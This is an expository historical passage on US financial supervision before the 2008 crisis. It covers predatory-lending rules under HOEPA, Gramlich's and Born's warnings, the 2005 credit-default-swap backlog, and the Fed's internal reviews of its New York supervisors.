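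At a second round of hearings in 2000, consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Garcia (2000), in *CU's History against Predatory Lending Practices*, urged the Fed on behalf of Consumers Union to use its rule-making authority against lenders who were stripping people of their homes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* describes two proposals that the Fed's staff then drafted. One would have barred all lenders from making mortgages based on the value of the house alone, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The staff expected it to affect mainly lenders that made loans without documents. The other proposal covered deceptive advertising, misrepresented terms and having borrowers sign blank forms.

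Fed officials rejected both. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, later told investigators that colleagues had feared a broad rule would stop honest loans and a detailed one would be easy to evade. The second fear was reasonable. In December 2001 the Fed lowered the rate trigger for first mortgages from 10 points to 8, the lowest the law allowed, and began to count the cost of credit insurance as a fee. Lenders cut their rates to stay below the new trigger, so coverage fell far short of the 38 percent that the Fed's economists thought possible. In 2005, when HOEPA lending peaked, the act covered about 36,000 loans, less than half of 1 percent of that year's refinance and home-improvement loans, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

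The insurance change worked much better. Lenders had been selling borrowers credit insurance with a single large premium, which they added to the loan. Once that premium counted toward the trigger, lenders largely abandoned this abusive practice. They also adjusted to the other change, but in a way that left their loans much as they were.

The Fed's forecast was wrong partly because the Fed did not know how many loans HOEPA already covered. Its economists estimated that the act had covered 9 percent of subprime first mortgages before the change, but in 2000 the Fed had admitted that it had no count of the home-equity loans covered. The Treasury and HUD had found, in a sample from six months of 1999, that less than 1 percent of subprime loans exceeded the rate trigger. A lenders' association told the Senate in 2001 that the act already covered 12.4 percent of first mortgages and 49.6 percent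 of second mortgages. Edward Gramlich, the Fed governor in charge of consumer affairs, later said that survey data from the industry had heavily influenced the Board's choice of triggers.

### Gramlich's testimony and his private proposal

Gramlich, a University of Michigan economist, served on the Board from 1997 to 2005. Many accounts describe him as the official who foresaw the crisis, although the economist Baker objected in *Rewriting history subprime crisis* that others had recognized the problem just as clearly. Gramlich's testimony to a House committee on May 24, 2000, was cautious. In *Predatory lending practices*, Gramlich (2000) called the evidence "essentially anecdotal" but thought there was enough of it to suggest a real problem. Abuses seemed most common among lenders that no examiner visited regularly. He doubted that new bans would help much, since some of the practices were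 already illegal and others harmed only certain borrowers. He thought stricter enforcement might be the best answer.

Gramlich worried that people would lose their homes and savings. He mentioned concerns about institutions that invested in predatory loans, but he did not predict that banks would fail.

Opponents of regulation used the lack of data to support their case. In August 2000 the staff of Senator Phil Gramm, the Banking Committee's chairman, reviewed replies from nine agencies and concluded that regulators had no definition of predatory lending and only anecdotal data (American Land Title Association, *Sen. Gramm Says Regulators' Responses Underscore Need For Defining 'Predatory Lending'*, 2000). Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center asked at a Fed meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" Her question was fair, because the agencies could have collected the data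 themselves. A joint HUD and Treasury task force, which held hearings in five cities in 2000, did find "patterns" of abuse, including forged signatures and invented incomes. In 2002 the Fed required lenders to report prices on their more expensive loans, but the requirement took effect only in 2004.

Around the time of his testimony, Gramlich made a bolder suggestion in private, that the Fed send examiners into the consumer-finance companies owned by bank holding companies. The Fed had formally declined to examine these companies routinely since January 1998. GAO had recommended much the same change in 1999, and the Fed had answered that routine examinations would be costly and would treat these affiliates differently from their independent competitors, which went unexamined.

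Gramlich knew that Greenspan disliked regulation, so he raised the idea with him privately before involving the other governors. Gramlich told the Wall Street Journal in June 2007, in an article that the blog Naked Capitalism reprinted, that Greenspan objected and he dropped the idea. Greenspan did not remember the conversation but confirmed his opposition. He said that auditing so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort, might have found little, and might have reduced the supply of subprime credit. He also worried that a lender would advertise itself as Fed-inspected and give customers a false sense of security.

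Greenspan's last point is reasonable, because a careless examination can be worse than none. But the Fed's own experience suggests that its examiners could find bad lending when they looked. In 2001 the New York Fed began to investigate CitiFinancial, Citigroup's subprime lender. In 2004 the Fed fined Citigroup $70 million, accusing CitiFinancial of turning personal loans into home loans without properly assessing whether borrowers could repay.

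The Fed also changed its approach somewhat before the crisis. In early 2004, National Mortgage News' *Fed eyes holding company subprime lending* reported that the Fed had issued new procedures for monitoring affiliates' lending and that compliance examinations had begun. GAO concluded that year that the Board was "well equipped" to monitor these companies routinely but had not done so because its authority was unclear. Routine examinations of subprime affiliates began only in July 2007, with a pilot program.

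### State laws and federal pre-emption

State officials acted sooner. In 1999, North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending. It restricted prepayment penalties and single-premium insurance, and banned "flipping", in which a lender repeatedly refinances the same borrower to collect more fees. At the House hearing in May 2000, Andrew Celli of the New York attorney general's office explained that lenders were avoiding HOEPA by pricing loans just below its triggers. By January 2004, 25 states had passed laws against predatory lending. State attorneys general also brought thousands of enforcement actions and won large settlements from Household Finance and Ameriquest, two of the biggest subprime lenders.

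Federal agencies then used pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law overrides conflicting state law, to limit what the states could do. The OTS held that its regulations left "no room for state regulation" of lending by federal thrifts, and argued that differing state rules would make credit more expensive. In 2004 the OCC took a similar position for national banks. *Fed Shrugged as Subprime Crisis Spread* (Andrews 2007) reports that the OCC also stopped states from investigating the banks' local subsidiaries. Lisa Madigan, the attorney general of Illinois, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that federal regulators' refusal to reform lending practices amounted to an "implicit endorsement of their legality".

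Several of the state laws would have made the buyer of a loan responsible for abuses the lender committed in making it. Kathleen Keest of the Center for Responsible Lending argued that this would have led investors to inspect the loans more closely. If she was right, pre-emption weakened both the protection of borrowers and a check on the quality of securities.

But pre-emption explains only part of the lending. Independent companies such as New Century and Ameriquest had no federal charter and were still mostly subject to state law, though some lenders used a 1982 federal act to get around state bans on prepayment penalties. Dugan (2010), who had become comptroller in 2005, testified that unregulated lenders and brokers took business from national banks and pressed them to lower their standards, and that the banks did so to a lesser extent. He was defending his own agency, but most subprime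 lending did happen outside national banks.

### Bair's code, the Greenlining meeting and the FBI

Sheila Bair became assistant Treasury secretary for financial institutions in 2001. Senator Sarbanes told her about rising foreclosures in Baltimore and asked her to read the HUD and Treasury report. She then tried to persuade lenders to accept a voluntary code of "best practices". Under the code, lenders would stop making loans that drained borrowers' equity and would let borrowers avoid a prepayment penalty by paying a higher interest rate. Bair asked Gramlich for help, and he made it clear that the Fed would not write rules.

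Accounts differ on why the code failed. Andrews reported that no lender would accept outside monitors, that many rejected the code itself, and that those who adopted it soon let their standards slip. Bair told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that some lenders had seemed willing. She said the Wall Street firms that securitized their loans refused because they feared legal liability if they failed to follow the code.

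In 2004, John Gamboa and Robert Gnaizda of the Greenlining Institute, a housing advocacy group in California, met Greenspan and warned him that deceptive lending was spreading. They asked him to speak publicly in favor of a voluntary code of conduct for lenders, which would have required no new rules or examiners. Gnaizda later said that Greenspan "just wasn't interested."

That September, Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal division, publicly warned that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. Financial institutions must report suspected crimes to the government, and the number of these reports about mortgages rose from 17,127 in fiscal year 2004 to 35,617 in 2006 and 63,713 in 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010). Some of the increase may have come from banks growing more alert,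 and nobody had good figures on the losses. But the fraud warnings should have interested bank supervisors because mortgage fraud, unlike predatory lending, mainly harms the lender or whoever buys the loan rather than the borrower.

### Gramlich's interview of August 2007

In *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), conducted for the Fed's oral history project on August 8, a month before he died, Gramlich confirmed that Greenspan had stopped the examinations of affiliates. He recalled that the proposal to examine them was the only major consumer proposal he and his colleagues had failed to get past the chairman, and he was delighted that the Fed had now reversed its position. His account was more complicated than the story that took hold after the subprime market collapsed, in which Gramlich proposed a remedy and Greenspan blocked it.

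But Gramlich did not think the examinations would have prevented the crisis. They might have done some good, he said, but affiliates "aren't the big problem". He mainly blamed the independent lenders, which he estimated made more than half of the loans and which the Fed had essentially no legal authority to supervise. The Fed could have tried to organize a joint effort with the other supervisors and the states, but, he said, "it never occurred to me to do that". He thought the senators who wanted to blame everything on the Fed were "just off base".

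The figures for 2005 support Gramlich. Companies without a federal supervisor made 52 percent of subprime mortgages that year, affiliates of banks and thrifts made 25 percent, and the banks and thrifts themselves made 23 percent. But in early 2004 he told a conference that holding-company affiliates made 43 percent and banks and thrifts another 40.8 percent, which leaves only about a sixth for all other lenders. Independent lenders did grow quickly, but the two sets of figures are so far apart that they probably classify companies differently. If the earlier figures were right, affiliate examinations would have reached much more of the market than Gramlich suggested in 2007.

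In defending the Fed, Gramlich also left out its power to write rules for independent lenders. HOEPA did not depend entirely on examiners, though he had said elsewhere that rules without them were "like a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat". For the high-cost loans it covered, borrowers could bring most of their legal claims against whoever had bought the loan. The Wall Street firms that turned down Bair's code were also worried about liability, so a broader rule might well have changed which loans they would buy. Gramlich said in the interview that HOEPA could be used against risky adjustable-rate loans, and that he would be "bugging" the staff about it if he were still on the Board.

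Gramlich also discussed interest rates, which the Fed had kept very low for two or three years in the early 2000s. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Greenspan said at the time that the policy was doing "some damage", although he did not know what it was. Gramlich confirmed this. He thought the damage was in the subprime market, where low rates had helped lenders sell loans with low introductory payments that later jumped. He had not made the connection at the time and had supported the low rates. If both men remembered correctly, the Fed's chairman suspected years before the crisis that his policy was causing harm he could not identify. That suspicion falls well short of recognizing that supervisors no longer understood the banks, and the evidence for it is recollections from 2007, when the damage in subprime was already well known.

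In a May 2004 speech quoted in *A Catastrophe Foretold* (Krugman 2007), Gramlich linked the growth of subprime lending to more delinquency and foreclosure. But in the last speech he prepared, *Booms and busts* (Gramlich 2007), he still considered the market a promising development because it had opened credit to low-income and minority borrowers.

### Why borrowers' losses did not look like banks' losses

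Jim Leach, the Republican who chaired the House banking committee from 1995 to 2000, recalled that Congress had treated the problem as consumer fraud and "not systemic danger". It was natural to read most of the complaints that way, because a loan can ruin the borrower without costing the lender money.

If an elderly homeowner with a house worth $100,000 takes out a $60,000 loan she cannot afford and defaults, the lender can sell the house for $90,000 and get all its money back, while she loses her home and much of her savings. This kind of abuse led to HOEPA, but a supervisor who cared only about the safety of banks could believe her complaint without worrying about the lender. By 2004, "piggyback" loans allowed many people to borrow the full price of a house. If a buyer with no savings borrows $100,000 to buy the same house and defaults, and the house sells for $90,000, the lender or investor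 loses $10,000 plus the costs of foreclosure. The same complaint about an unaffordable loan is then also a warning about the lender's solvency.

Supervisors who dismissed the early reports made a different mistake from those who misjudged CDOs. The Fed's leaders knew that abuses existed and had the legal power to restrict them, but they put the supply of credit first and doubted that rules would work. This was mostly a failure to act. It became a failure of understanding when lending changed and supervisors did not see that complaints about the treatment of borrowers had become evidence about the value of mortgages and the securities made from them.

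A few people did make that connection early. Besides Bentsen and Ackelsberg, Ellen Seidman, who headed the OTS, testified in 2000 that predatory lending raised serious concerns about the safety of banks. None of them described how losses might reach the top-rated tranches of CDOs or a company like AIG. A supervisor could have detected bad lending from their warnings by about 2000, but could not have learned from them how much of the risk Citigroup was carrying.

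### The lending guidance of 2006 and 2007

Bank supervisors understood the danger of subprime loans that banks made or held themselves. In 1999 the OCC closed Keystone, a small West Virginia bank that had grossly overvalued the riskiest tranches of its own subprime securities. In joint guidance in March of that year, the federal agencies told banks to hold extra capital against subprime loans and warned that investors in mortgage securities could "quickly lose their appetite for risk". New guidance in January 2001 called for one and a half to three times as much capital as for similar ordinary loans, and for closer scrutiny of any bank whose subprime program exceeded 25 percent of its core capital. But the guidance described how supervisors would judge the firms they examined, so unlike a HOEPA rule, it did not bind independent lenders.

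Lending standards fell sharply from 2004, and the Fed's survey of banks recorded the decline. Lenders offered "stated-income" loans, on which nobody checked the borrower's earnings, and "option" mortgages, which let people pay so little each month that their debt grew. The Center for Responsible Lending analyzed loan records from around the country and found that default rates on subprime loans rose to 20 percent in cities where house prices had stopped rising. According to Andrews, no federal agency had examined what would happen if prices stopped rising everywhere.

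In December 2005 the agencies proposed guidance on interest-only and option mortgages, and they took until September 2006 to agree on it. It did not cover the typical subprime loan, which had a low rate for two years and a higher one afterwards. Bair, who by then chaired the FDIC, called this a "gaping hole". "We hadn't really focused on that," said Dugan, the comptroller, who had pushed hard for the guidance. He explained that subprime lending was a smaller part of the business of the national banks he supervised. This suggests that each agency judged a product's importance by how much of it appeared in the firms it examined, even though the loans later reached banks as securities.

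In March 2007 the agencies proposed a statement on subprime loans under which lenders should verify that borrowers could afford the payments after the rate went up. Some policymakers resisted, and Dugan admitted that he too had had concerns until the public comments persuaded him. The agencies completed the standards on June 29, 2007 (the Commission's staff give the date as June 28). By then more than 30 subprime lenders had gone out of business, and within two months almost no subprime lending remained.

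## Warnings about derivatives and credit booms, 1994 to 2006

While legal-aid lawyers and state prosecutors warned that subprime loans were harming borrowers, a few officials and economists warned that derivatives trading among dealers and the debt built up in good times threatened the financial system. Some also identified gaps in what supervisors could see, and supervisors closed one of these gaps before the crisis.

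### GAO's report of 1994

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a bond. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and traders use them to bet on those changes. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, and dealers negotiate the rest privately, or "over the counter." The usual measure of the market's size is the notional amount, the sum on which the two parties calculate their payments. If two firms swap interest payments on $100 million, that is the notional amount, but they exchange only the difference between the two payments.

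By the end of 1992 the notional amount of derivatives had reached at least $12.1 trillion, and several congressional committees asked GAO to investigate. GAO published its findings in *Financial Derivatives* (1994). The next day its head, Charles Bowsher (1994), summarized them for a House subcommittee in testimony also titled *Financial Derivatives*. Fifteen dealers handled much of the American over-the-counter business, and they traded heavily with one another. Bowsher said that if one suddenly failed or stopped trading, markets could seize up and the other dealers, including banks with federally insured deposits, could be in danger. The government would probably intervene, perhaps at taxpayers' expense.

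GAO also found gaps in federal oversight of derivatives dealers. Bank supervisors had authority over all of a banking group's financial activities, but securities firms and insurers dealt in derivatives through affiliates. The SEC had limited authority over the securities firms' affiliates, and no federal body oversaw the insurers' affiliates. Derivatives activity was growing faster at these less supervised firms than at banks. From 1990 to 1992 it grew by 100 percent at insurers and 77 percent at securities firms, compared with 41 percent at banks.

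GAO recommended that Congress put every major derivatives dealer under federal supervision. It also wanted regulators to keep a shared central record of how heavily each dealer depended on particular trading partners and where its derivatives earnings came from.

Greenspan told the subcommittee that private counterparties already regulated derivatives dealers heavily, protecting themselves by insisting that the dealers hold enough capital. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman, agreed in his testimony, *Derivative Financial Instruments* (1994), that regulators needed to examine such complex products carefully. But he did not think the SEC needed new powers over securities firms' affiliates, although he conceded under questioning that it could not force the affiliates to submit to examination.

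Congress did not require federal supervision of all the dealers. Instead, six large securities firms formed the Derivatives Policy Group, which in March 1995 issued a voluntary framework under which firms would estimate their risks with their own models, have the models independently checked and share the results with regulators. When GAO later closed its recommendation to Congress, it commented that this voluntary effort, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency for legislation. In 2005, Rajan would question this kind of reasoning, which treated a clean record as reassurance.

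Regulators revised their capital rules to cover more of the risks in derivatives. But they rejected the central record as needlessly expensive, and said they already shared information informally when they needed it. GAO's follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), found that many of the agency's original concerns were still valid.

The central record would have given supervisors knowledge they could not get by examining one dealer at a time. An examiner at a bank can see that the bank has bought protection from an insurer, but not that ten other banks have bought the same protection from that insurer. Supervisors had never had this knowledge, so they did not gradually lose it. Anyone who read GAO's report could have learned of the gap 13 years before the crisis. But GAO could not have warned about the credit default swaps that later ruined AIG, because such swaps had only just come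 into use.

### Brooksley Born's questions and the act of 2000

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American trading in futures, which are standardized contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. In 1993 it exempted most swaps from its rules, as long as the parties did not standardize them or trade them through an exchange-like system. By 1998 some swaps were becoming more standardized, and firms were proposing central systems to trade and process them. The CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, wanted to know whether the exemption still made sense.

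On May 7, 1998, the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a "concept release", which is a list of questions that comes before any proposed rule. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital, keep records and report their trades. It also asked about clearing, in which a central body stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. The CFTC cited the market's rapid growth, its less experienced new users and a series of large, well-publicized losses. These concerns were narrower than GAO's fear that one dealer's failure could endanger the others. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen its rules, and it promised to apply any new restrictions only to future contracts.

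Other officials had tried to stop Born before the release appeared. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* draws on government records to describe a meeting in April at which they argued with her. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, recounts a call from Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, who reportedly said that 13 bankers in his office were predicting that Born would cause "the worst financial crisis since World War II". On the day of the release, the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Fed and the SEC published a *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt 1998) expressing "grave concerns". They doubted that the CFTC had authority over these contracts and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

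Their legal argument had some force. GAO's *Commodity Exchange Act Issues Remain* had explained that the law generally required futures to trade on exchanges, and that swaps resembled futures closely enough for a court to possibly classify them as such. A firm that had lost money on a swap might then argue that the contract was illegal and refuse to pay. By asking how it should regulate swaps, the CFTC seemed to suggest that they might be futures. The SEC told Congress that this was "particularly troubling", because in its view traditional swaps were not futures. The CFTC had tried to prevent the problem by stating that all existing exemptions remained in force. Even if its critics were right about the law, they had not shown how much risk the dealers were carrying or who would find out.

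In July, Born told a House committee that she opposed a bill that would have prevented the CFTC from acting on swaps even in an emergency (*The Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, 1998). Six days later she made the same objection to the Treasury's draft legislation. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which had large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Golub and colleagues found in the transcript of the Fed's policy meeting that month that Governor Laurence Meyer said he was getting calls from "reporters who knew more about LTCM than I did". Federal agencies supervised the banks that lent to hedge funds, though not the funds themselves.

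The fund's near failure did not help Born. Michael Greenberger (2011), who had helped draft the release, told the Senate that Congress had blocked it. In late 1998 the chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees asked the President's Working Group (the heads of the Treasury, Fed, SEC and CFTC) to study these derivatives. The Senate chairman said at a later U.S. Senate hearing that they made the request after the turmoil of 1998, and because the CFTC had seemed ready to regulate the contracts alone. The group reported in November 1999, after Born had left office, and unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law.

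Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, called it the most significant change to futures law in 25 years. Bank supervisors could still examine a bank's derivatives, but the act removed one way to get reports from the whole market. Congress reversed course in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which provided for overseeing dealers and clearing standardized contracts (CFTC, *FY 2010 Performance and Accountability Report*), two subjects Born had asked about 12 years earlier. Her inquiry might not have prevented the crisis. The market figures in her release were for interest-rate and currency contracts, and nobody knows whether the resulting rules would have covered credit default swaps at AIG.

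### Borio and White on credit booms

Claudio Borio and William White worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, which serves central banks and hosts their meetings. In August 2003, two years before Rajan's talk at Jackson Hole, they presented *Whither monetary and financial stability* (Borio and White, 2004) there with Greenspan in the audience. They tried to explain why banking crises had become more common since the 1980s even though central banks had brought inflation under control.

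Borio and White argued that when house or share prices rise, borrowers can offer more valuable collateral and lenders feel safer, so credit expands and pushes prices higher. Governments had removed many controls on lending, which let this continue for longer. Banks and rating agencies are fairly good at judging which of two borrowers is riskier, but poor at judging how the risk of all borrowers changes over time. Most measures of risk are therefore lowest near the peak of a boom, when debts are largest. Borio and White cited tests in which unusually high credit and share prices had preceded most banking crises.

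Success against inflation could make a boom worse. Central banks normally raise interest rates when consumer prices start to climb. But if people trust the central bank to keep inflation low, they hold back on wage and price increases, and a boom can run for years without causing inflation, so the central bank sees no reason to raise rates. Borio and White called this the "paradox of credibility".

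They proposed that supervisors make banks build up capital and reserves in good times to draw on in bad ones. They also proposed that central banks occasionally raise interest rates to restrain a credit boom, even when inflation was low.

In discussing the first remedy, they wrote that supervisors felt they still lacked "adequate tools" for judging how risk across the whole system was changing. The banks' internal risk systems, on which supervisors increasingly relied, took little account of booms and tended to assume that current conditions would continue. A supervisor who relied on such a system during a boom would share the bank's optimism. The remark about tools was in print about four years before the crisis and described a weakness that supervisors themselves recognized, so it bears directly on whether anyone could have detected the loss of understanding. It concerned risk across the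 whole system, however, and does not show that supervisors had stopped understanding any particular bank.

The debate centered on whether central banks should raise interest rates to restrain a boom. Borio and White summarized the objections of Greenspan, Bernanke and others, who argued that a central bank could not reliably identify a dangerous boom in time. A small rate increase might do nothing, while a large one might cause the recession it was meant to prevent. If the policy worked, the public would see the harm it did but not the crisis it had prevented. Borio and White replied that central banks already relied on quantities that were just as hard to measure, such as unused capacity in the economy. They also argued that a central bank did not have to prove that prices were too high, only that credit and prices together had reached levels that often led to trouble.

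The Fed preferred to wait for a bubble to burst and then cut interest rates. Golub and colleagues found that the Fed's success after technology shares fell in 2001 had strengthened its confidence in this approach. But that episode did not involve heavy borrowing and securitization, so it was a poor test of what would happen if house prices fell.

White repeated the argument in a 2006 paper on whether stable prices were enough. After the crisis, Balzli and Schiessl (2009) reported in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* that central bankers had preferred to listen to Greenspan. The 2003 paper was less alarming than that title suggests. Borio and White worried that low interest rates were encouraging households to borrow more, which could become a problem if house prices weakened. But they also wrote that derivatives had helped banks in some countries spread risk more widely, and they credited better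 supervision with some of the financial system's recent resilience.

### The backlog of credit default swaps

Supervisors did act on another problem in the derivatives market, a backlog of unconfirmed trades. The notional amount of credit default swaps grew from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion at the end of 2006, and dealers and their customers could not process the paperwork fast enough. A dealer typically typed up the terms of each trade and faxed them to the customer, which compared them with its own records and faxed back a signed copy. By September 2005 the 14 largest dealers were waiting for more than 150,000 of these confirmations, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007).

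Hedge funds added to the delay by passing their side of a contract to another firm without telling the original dealer. They did this to avoid the fee dealers charged for ending a contract early. The standard contract required the dealer's consent, but dealers accepted the transfers afterwards because they feared losing business. Some dealers learned they had a new counterparty only when a quarterly premium arrived from an unfamiliar firm, perhaps 90 days later. Until then, a dealer could not be sure who would owe it money after a default. An official at the FSA, the British supervisor, called the backlog "an accident waiting to happen".

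American bank examiners had noticed backlogs at individual banks in late 2003 and pressed each bank to improve, but by the spring of 2005 they could see that this was not enough. The FSA had written to dealers in February to express concern. At an industry conference, Gay Huey Evans, an FSA director, told dealers not to "wait for the train to derail", while a Goldman Sachs trader said his firm's backlog had already fallen massively (GlobalCapital, *CDS Confirms Debate Rages On*). In July an industry group led by Gerald Corrigan, a Goldman Sachs executive and former president of the New York Fed, warned that the default of a widely traded company could make it hard for firms to settle their contracts on time.

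In September 2005 the New York Fed called the 14 dealers to a meeting with their supervisors from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The dealers agreed to targets for reducing the backlog and to monthly progress reports. Staff from pairs of dealers met and compared their trades until nearly all matched. Dealers also canceled trades that offset one another and moved most new ones to an electronic system. Under a new industry agreement, hedge funds had to get the dealer's consent before transferring a trade, and the dealers promised to answer within two hours.

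| Measure for the 14 dealers | September 2005 | October 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed trades | 153,860 | 37,306 |
| Unconfirmed for more than 30 days | 97,650 | 5,558 |
| Transferred trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | about 39,500 | about 940 |
| Share of trades confirmed electronically | 46% | 85% |
| New trades in the month | about 130,000 | 190,849 |

The dealers beat every interim target and cleared the worst of the old backlog, even though they were trading more. But by March 2007, when four more dealers were reporting and trading was much heavier, 11,940 trades had still gone unconfirmed for more than 30 days. A broader industry survey found that the average backlog rose from 5.5 days of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, according to *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen*.

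Supervisors succeeded partly because everyone could count the unconfirmed trades. A dealer could not use its models to argue that its backlog was harmless, and supervisors could set a target and check each month whether the dealers had met it. The dealers also all had the same problem. A dealer that refused unannounced transfers on its own might have lost customers to its rivals, but none lost an advantage when all 14 refused together. The dealers could also enforce the agreement themselves, because hedge funds passed nearly all their trades to other dealers, and the original dealer would discover any breach.

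The remedy also required few resources. The electronic system had existed since late 2003, and one securities firm assigned about 30 employees and 20 consultants to its backlog, a small number for a large Wall Street firm. Nobody had to give up a profitable business or admit that an asset was worth less than its recorded value. Even so, almost two years passed between the first examiners' discovery and the meeting in New York. No agency supervised all 14 dealers, and none knew how large the total backlog was until the dealers began to report together.

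### What the trade counts left out

The new reports showed supervisors how many trades the dealers had made and how quickly they had confirmed them, but not who would bear the losses if many borrowers defaulted. Suppose dealers buy protection through 1,000 swaps, each covering $50 million of mortgage securities, and every party confirms its trades within a day. The backlog would be zero whether 100 firms had each sold ten of the swaps or a single insurer had sold them all. But if the securities lost 20 percent of their value, each of the 100 firms would owe $100 million, while the single insurer would owe $10 billion and might be unable to pay.

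Supervisors could not have used the monthly reports to distinguish between these markets. A data company added the dealers' figures together to keep each firm's business confidential, so each supervisor saw only the totals and the figures for its own firms. AIG was not one of the 14 dealers, so its sales of protection could appear only as the other side of their trades. Notional amounts would not have been enough to distinguish the markets either because, as GAO noted, they indicate how much business firms are doing but not necessarily how much they could lose.

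Dealers and their supervisors told GAO that the dealers were generally recording their trades promptly and managing the risk of falling prices and defaults. GAO examined only how trades were processed, not whether credit derivatives endangered the financial system. In November 2006 the industry opened a central database of credit derivatives. It might eventually have helped supervisors add up each seller's commitments, but it covered only contracts standard enough for electronic confirmation. GAO had first asked for a central record of dealers' exposures in 1994. In 2009 it told Congress that no single regulator had authority over everyone in the credit default swap market, which made the risk to the system difficult to monitor.

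## What supervisors' internal reviews recorded

In May 2005, officials from the Chicago, Cleveland and Richmond Reserve Banks spent two weeks reviewing the New York Fed's supervisors. This was four months before the New York Fed called the swap dealers together to clear their backlog. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2005) records the officials' findings on the largest banks. They wrote more than two years before the crisis, so knowledge of which banks later got into trouble could not have influenced their judgments.

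### The 2005 review

New York's large-bank unit oversaw 12 institutions, including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. A "relationship team" followed each one all year and was supposed to know its business thoroughly. A group of risk specialists moved between firms, examining subjects such as credit or capital markets. The specialists could compare one bank with another, but they depended on the relationship team to tell them how each bank worked.

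The reviewers found that the relationship teams were short of people and experience. They were most concerned about Citigroup, where staff had left and the number of examiners had not kept up with the bank's problems. The team spent much of its energy on compliance, governance and requests for information, which left less time to watch for new risks. On more than one team, members had served an average of less than 15 months.

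The New York Fed's guidelines called for a fresh risk assessment of each firm every six months, but several assessments were more than 12 months old. Examiners often kept no notes of their meetings with bank managers, or did not put them where colleagues could find them. The New York Fed's managers admitted that it had long had a culture in which "knowledge is power" and staff shared information only with those who needed it. The OCC, which supervised Citigroup's national bank, could read the Fed's documents in a shared database but did not post its own.

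These problems made each other worse. A new examiner had little time to learn from the departing one, few notes to read and perhaps an outdated risk assessment. The quickest way to learn about the bank would have been to ask it. A team could lose its independent view of a bank through ordinary staff changes, without anyone deciding to trust the bank more. The reviewers warned that the lack of staff "may result in late reaction to address emerging risk areas".

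The reviewers also praised much of New York's work, calling its way of organizing supervision a best practice within the Fed and crediting its managers with a "strong understanding" of each institution. They wrote that the teams' work produced a "comprehensive and current understanding" of the banks, which is hard to reconcile with risk assessments a year out of date. One explanation is that they judged understanding mainly from conversations and finished documents. They found the examination memos clear and well supported but did not review the examiners' working papers, so they had less basis for judging whether a memo about Citigroup was right than whether it was well argued.

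The review never mentions subprime mortgages, CDOs or SIVs. It is evidence that the teams were losing the means to understand large banks, which is weaker than evidence that they had already stopped understanding them. It is also a draft, although Fed staff repeated its main findings in later memoranda. A reader today naturally picks out the warning about Citigroup from 11 pages of mostly routine comments. The best reason to take the warning seriously is what Fed officials wrote over the next four years.

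### The same criticisms from 2002 to 2009

Staffing had been a problem since at least 2002, when reviewers reported that high turnover among specialists in market and liquidity risk had led managers to fill posts with people who lacked the right qualifications. The Federal Reserve's *2009 New York Operations Review* (2009), an internal memorandum from that November, called late work a "long-standing criticism" of the New York supervisors. Staff at the Board of Governors in Washington raised it in their annual evaluations for each year from 2005 to 2008. New York added people to the large-bank teams after 2005, but Board staff expressed concern in the 2006 and 2007 evaluations that it still did not have enough.

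The examiners' job was also growing. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2008), an internal memorandum, records that the assets of bank holding companies in the New York district rose 182 percent from 2000 to 2007, while the number of companies fell slightly. The average company was almost three times as large by the end. A team with the same number of equally capable examiners would have had much more to understand.

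The memorandum also summarizes the Board's evaluation for 2007. Board staff rated New York's supervision "generally satisfactory" and said that the teams had provided useful insight during that year's market turmoil. But the turmoil had shown that the teams lacked some information and had assessed risks and controls too optimistically. Board staff noted these weaknesses particularly at Citigroup and at two firms whose names the Fed removed before the document became public.

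The 2005 reviewers had warned that the Citigroup team might react late to new risks, and Citigroup was one of the firms where Board staff later found supervisors too optimistic. This is good evidence that someone could have detected the problem at least two years before the crisis. But even a larger, more experienced team might have been just as optimistic if it had relied on the same bank reports. The reviewers had also found milder staffing problems at other firms.

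Some examiners could still form an independent view of a complicated business. In October and November 2005, Fed and OCC examiners spent two weeks reviewing Citibank's structured credit business in London, concentrating on its "correlation book", a set of trades whose value depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together. In an internal note, *Citibank London Correlation Book*, Vourvoulias (2005) rated the price risk as high and warned that a change in market liquidity or errors in the bank's models could "considerably impair results". The note makes it hard to claim that supervisors as a body had stopped understanding such products by 2005, although it covered only one trading book and did not forecast a mortgage crisis. The London examiners' understanding might not have reached the people judging Citigroup as a whole.

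The Fed scheduled another full review of New York for September 8 to 26, 2008. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the reviewers completed only preliminary work. In January 2009, after the losses had made it obvious which skills their staff lacked, New York's managers named those gaps as the chief risk facing the supervision group. They began hiring specialists in securitization, derivatives, mortgage lending and risk modeling, among other fields.

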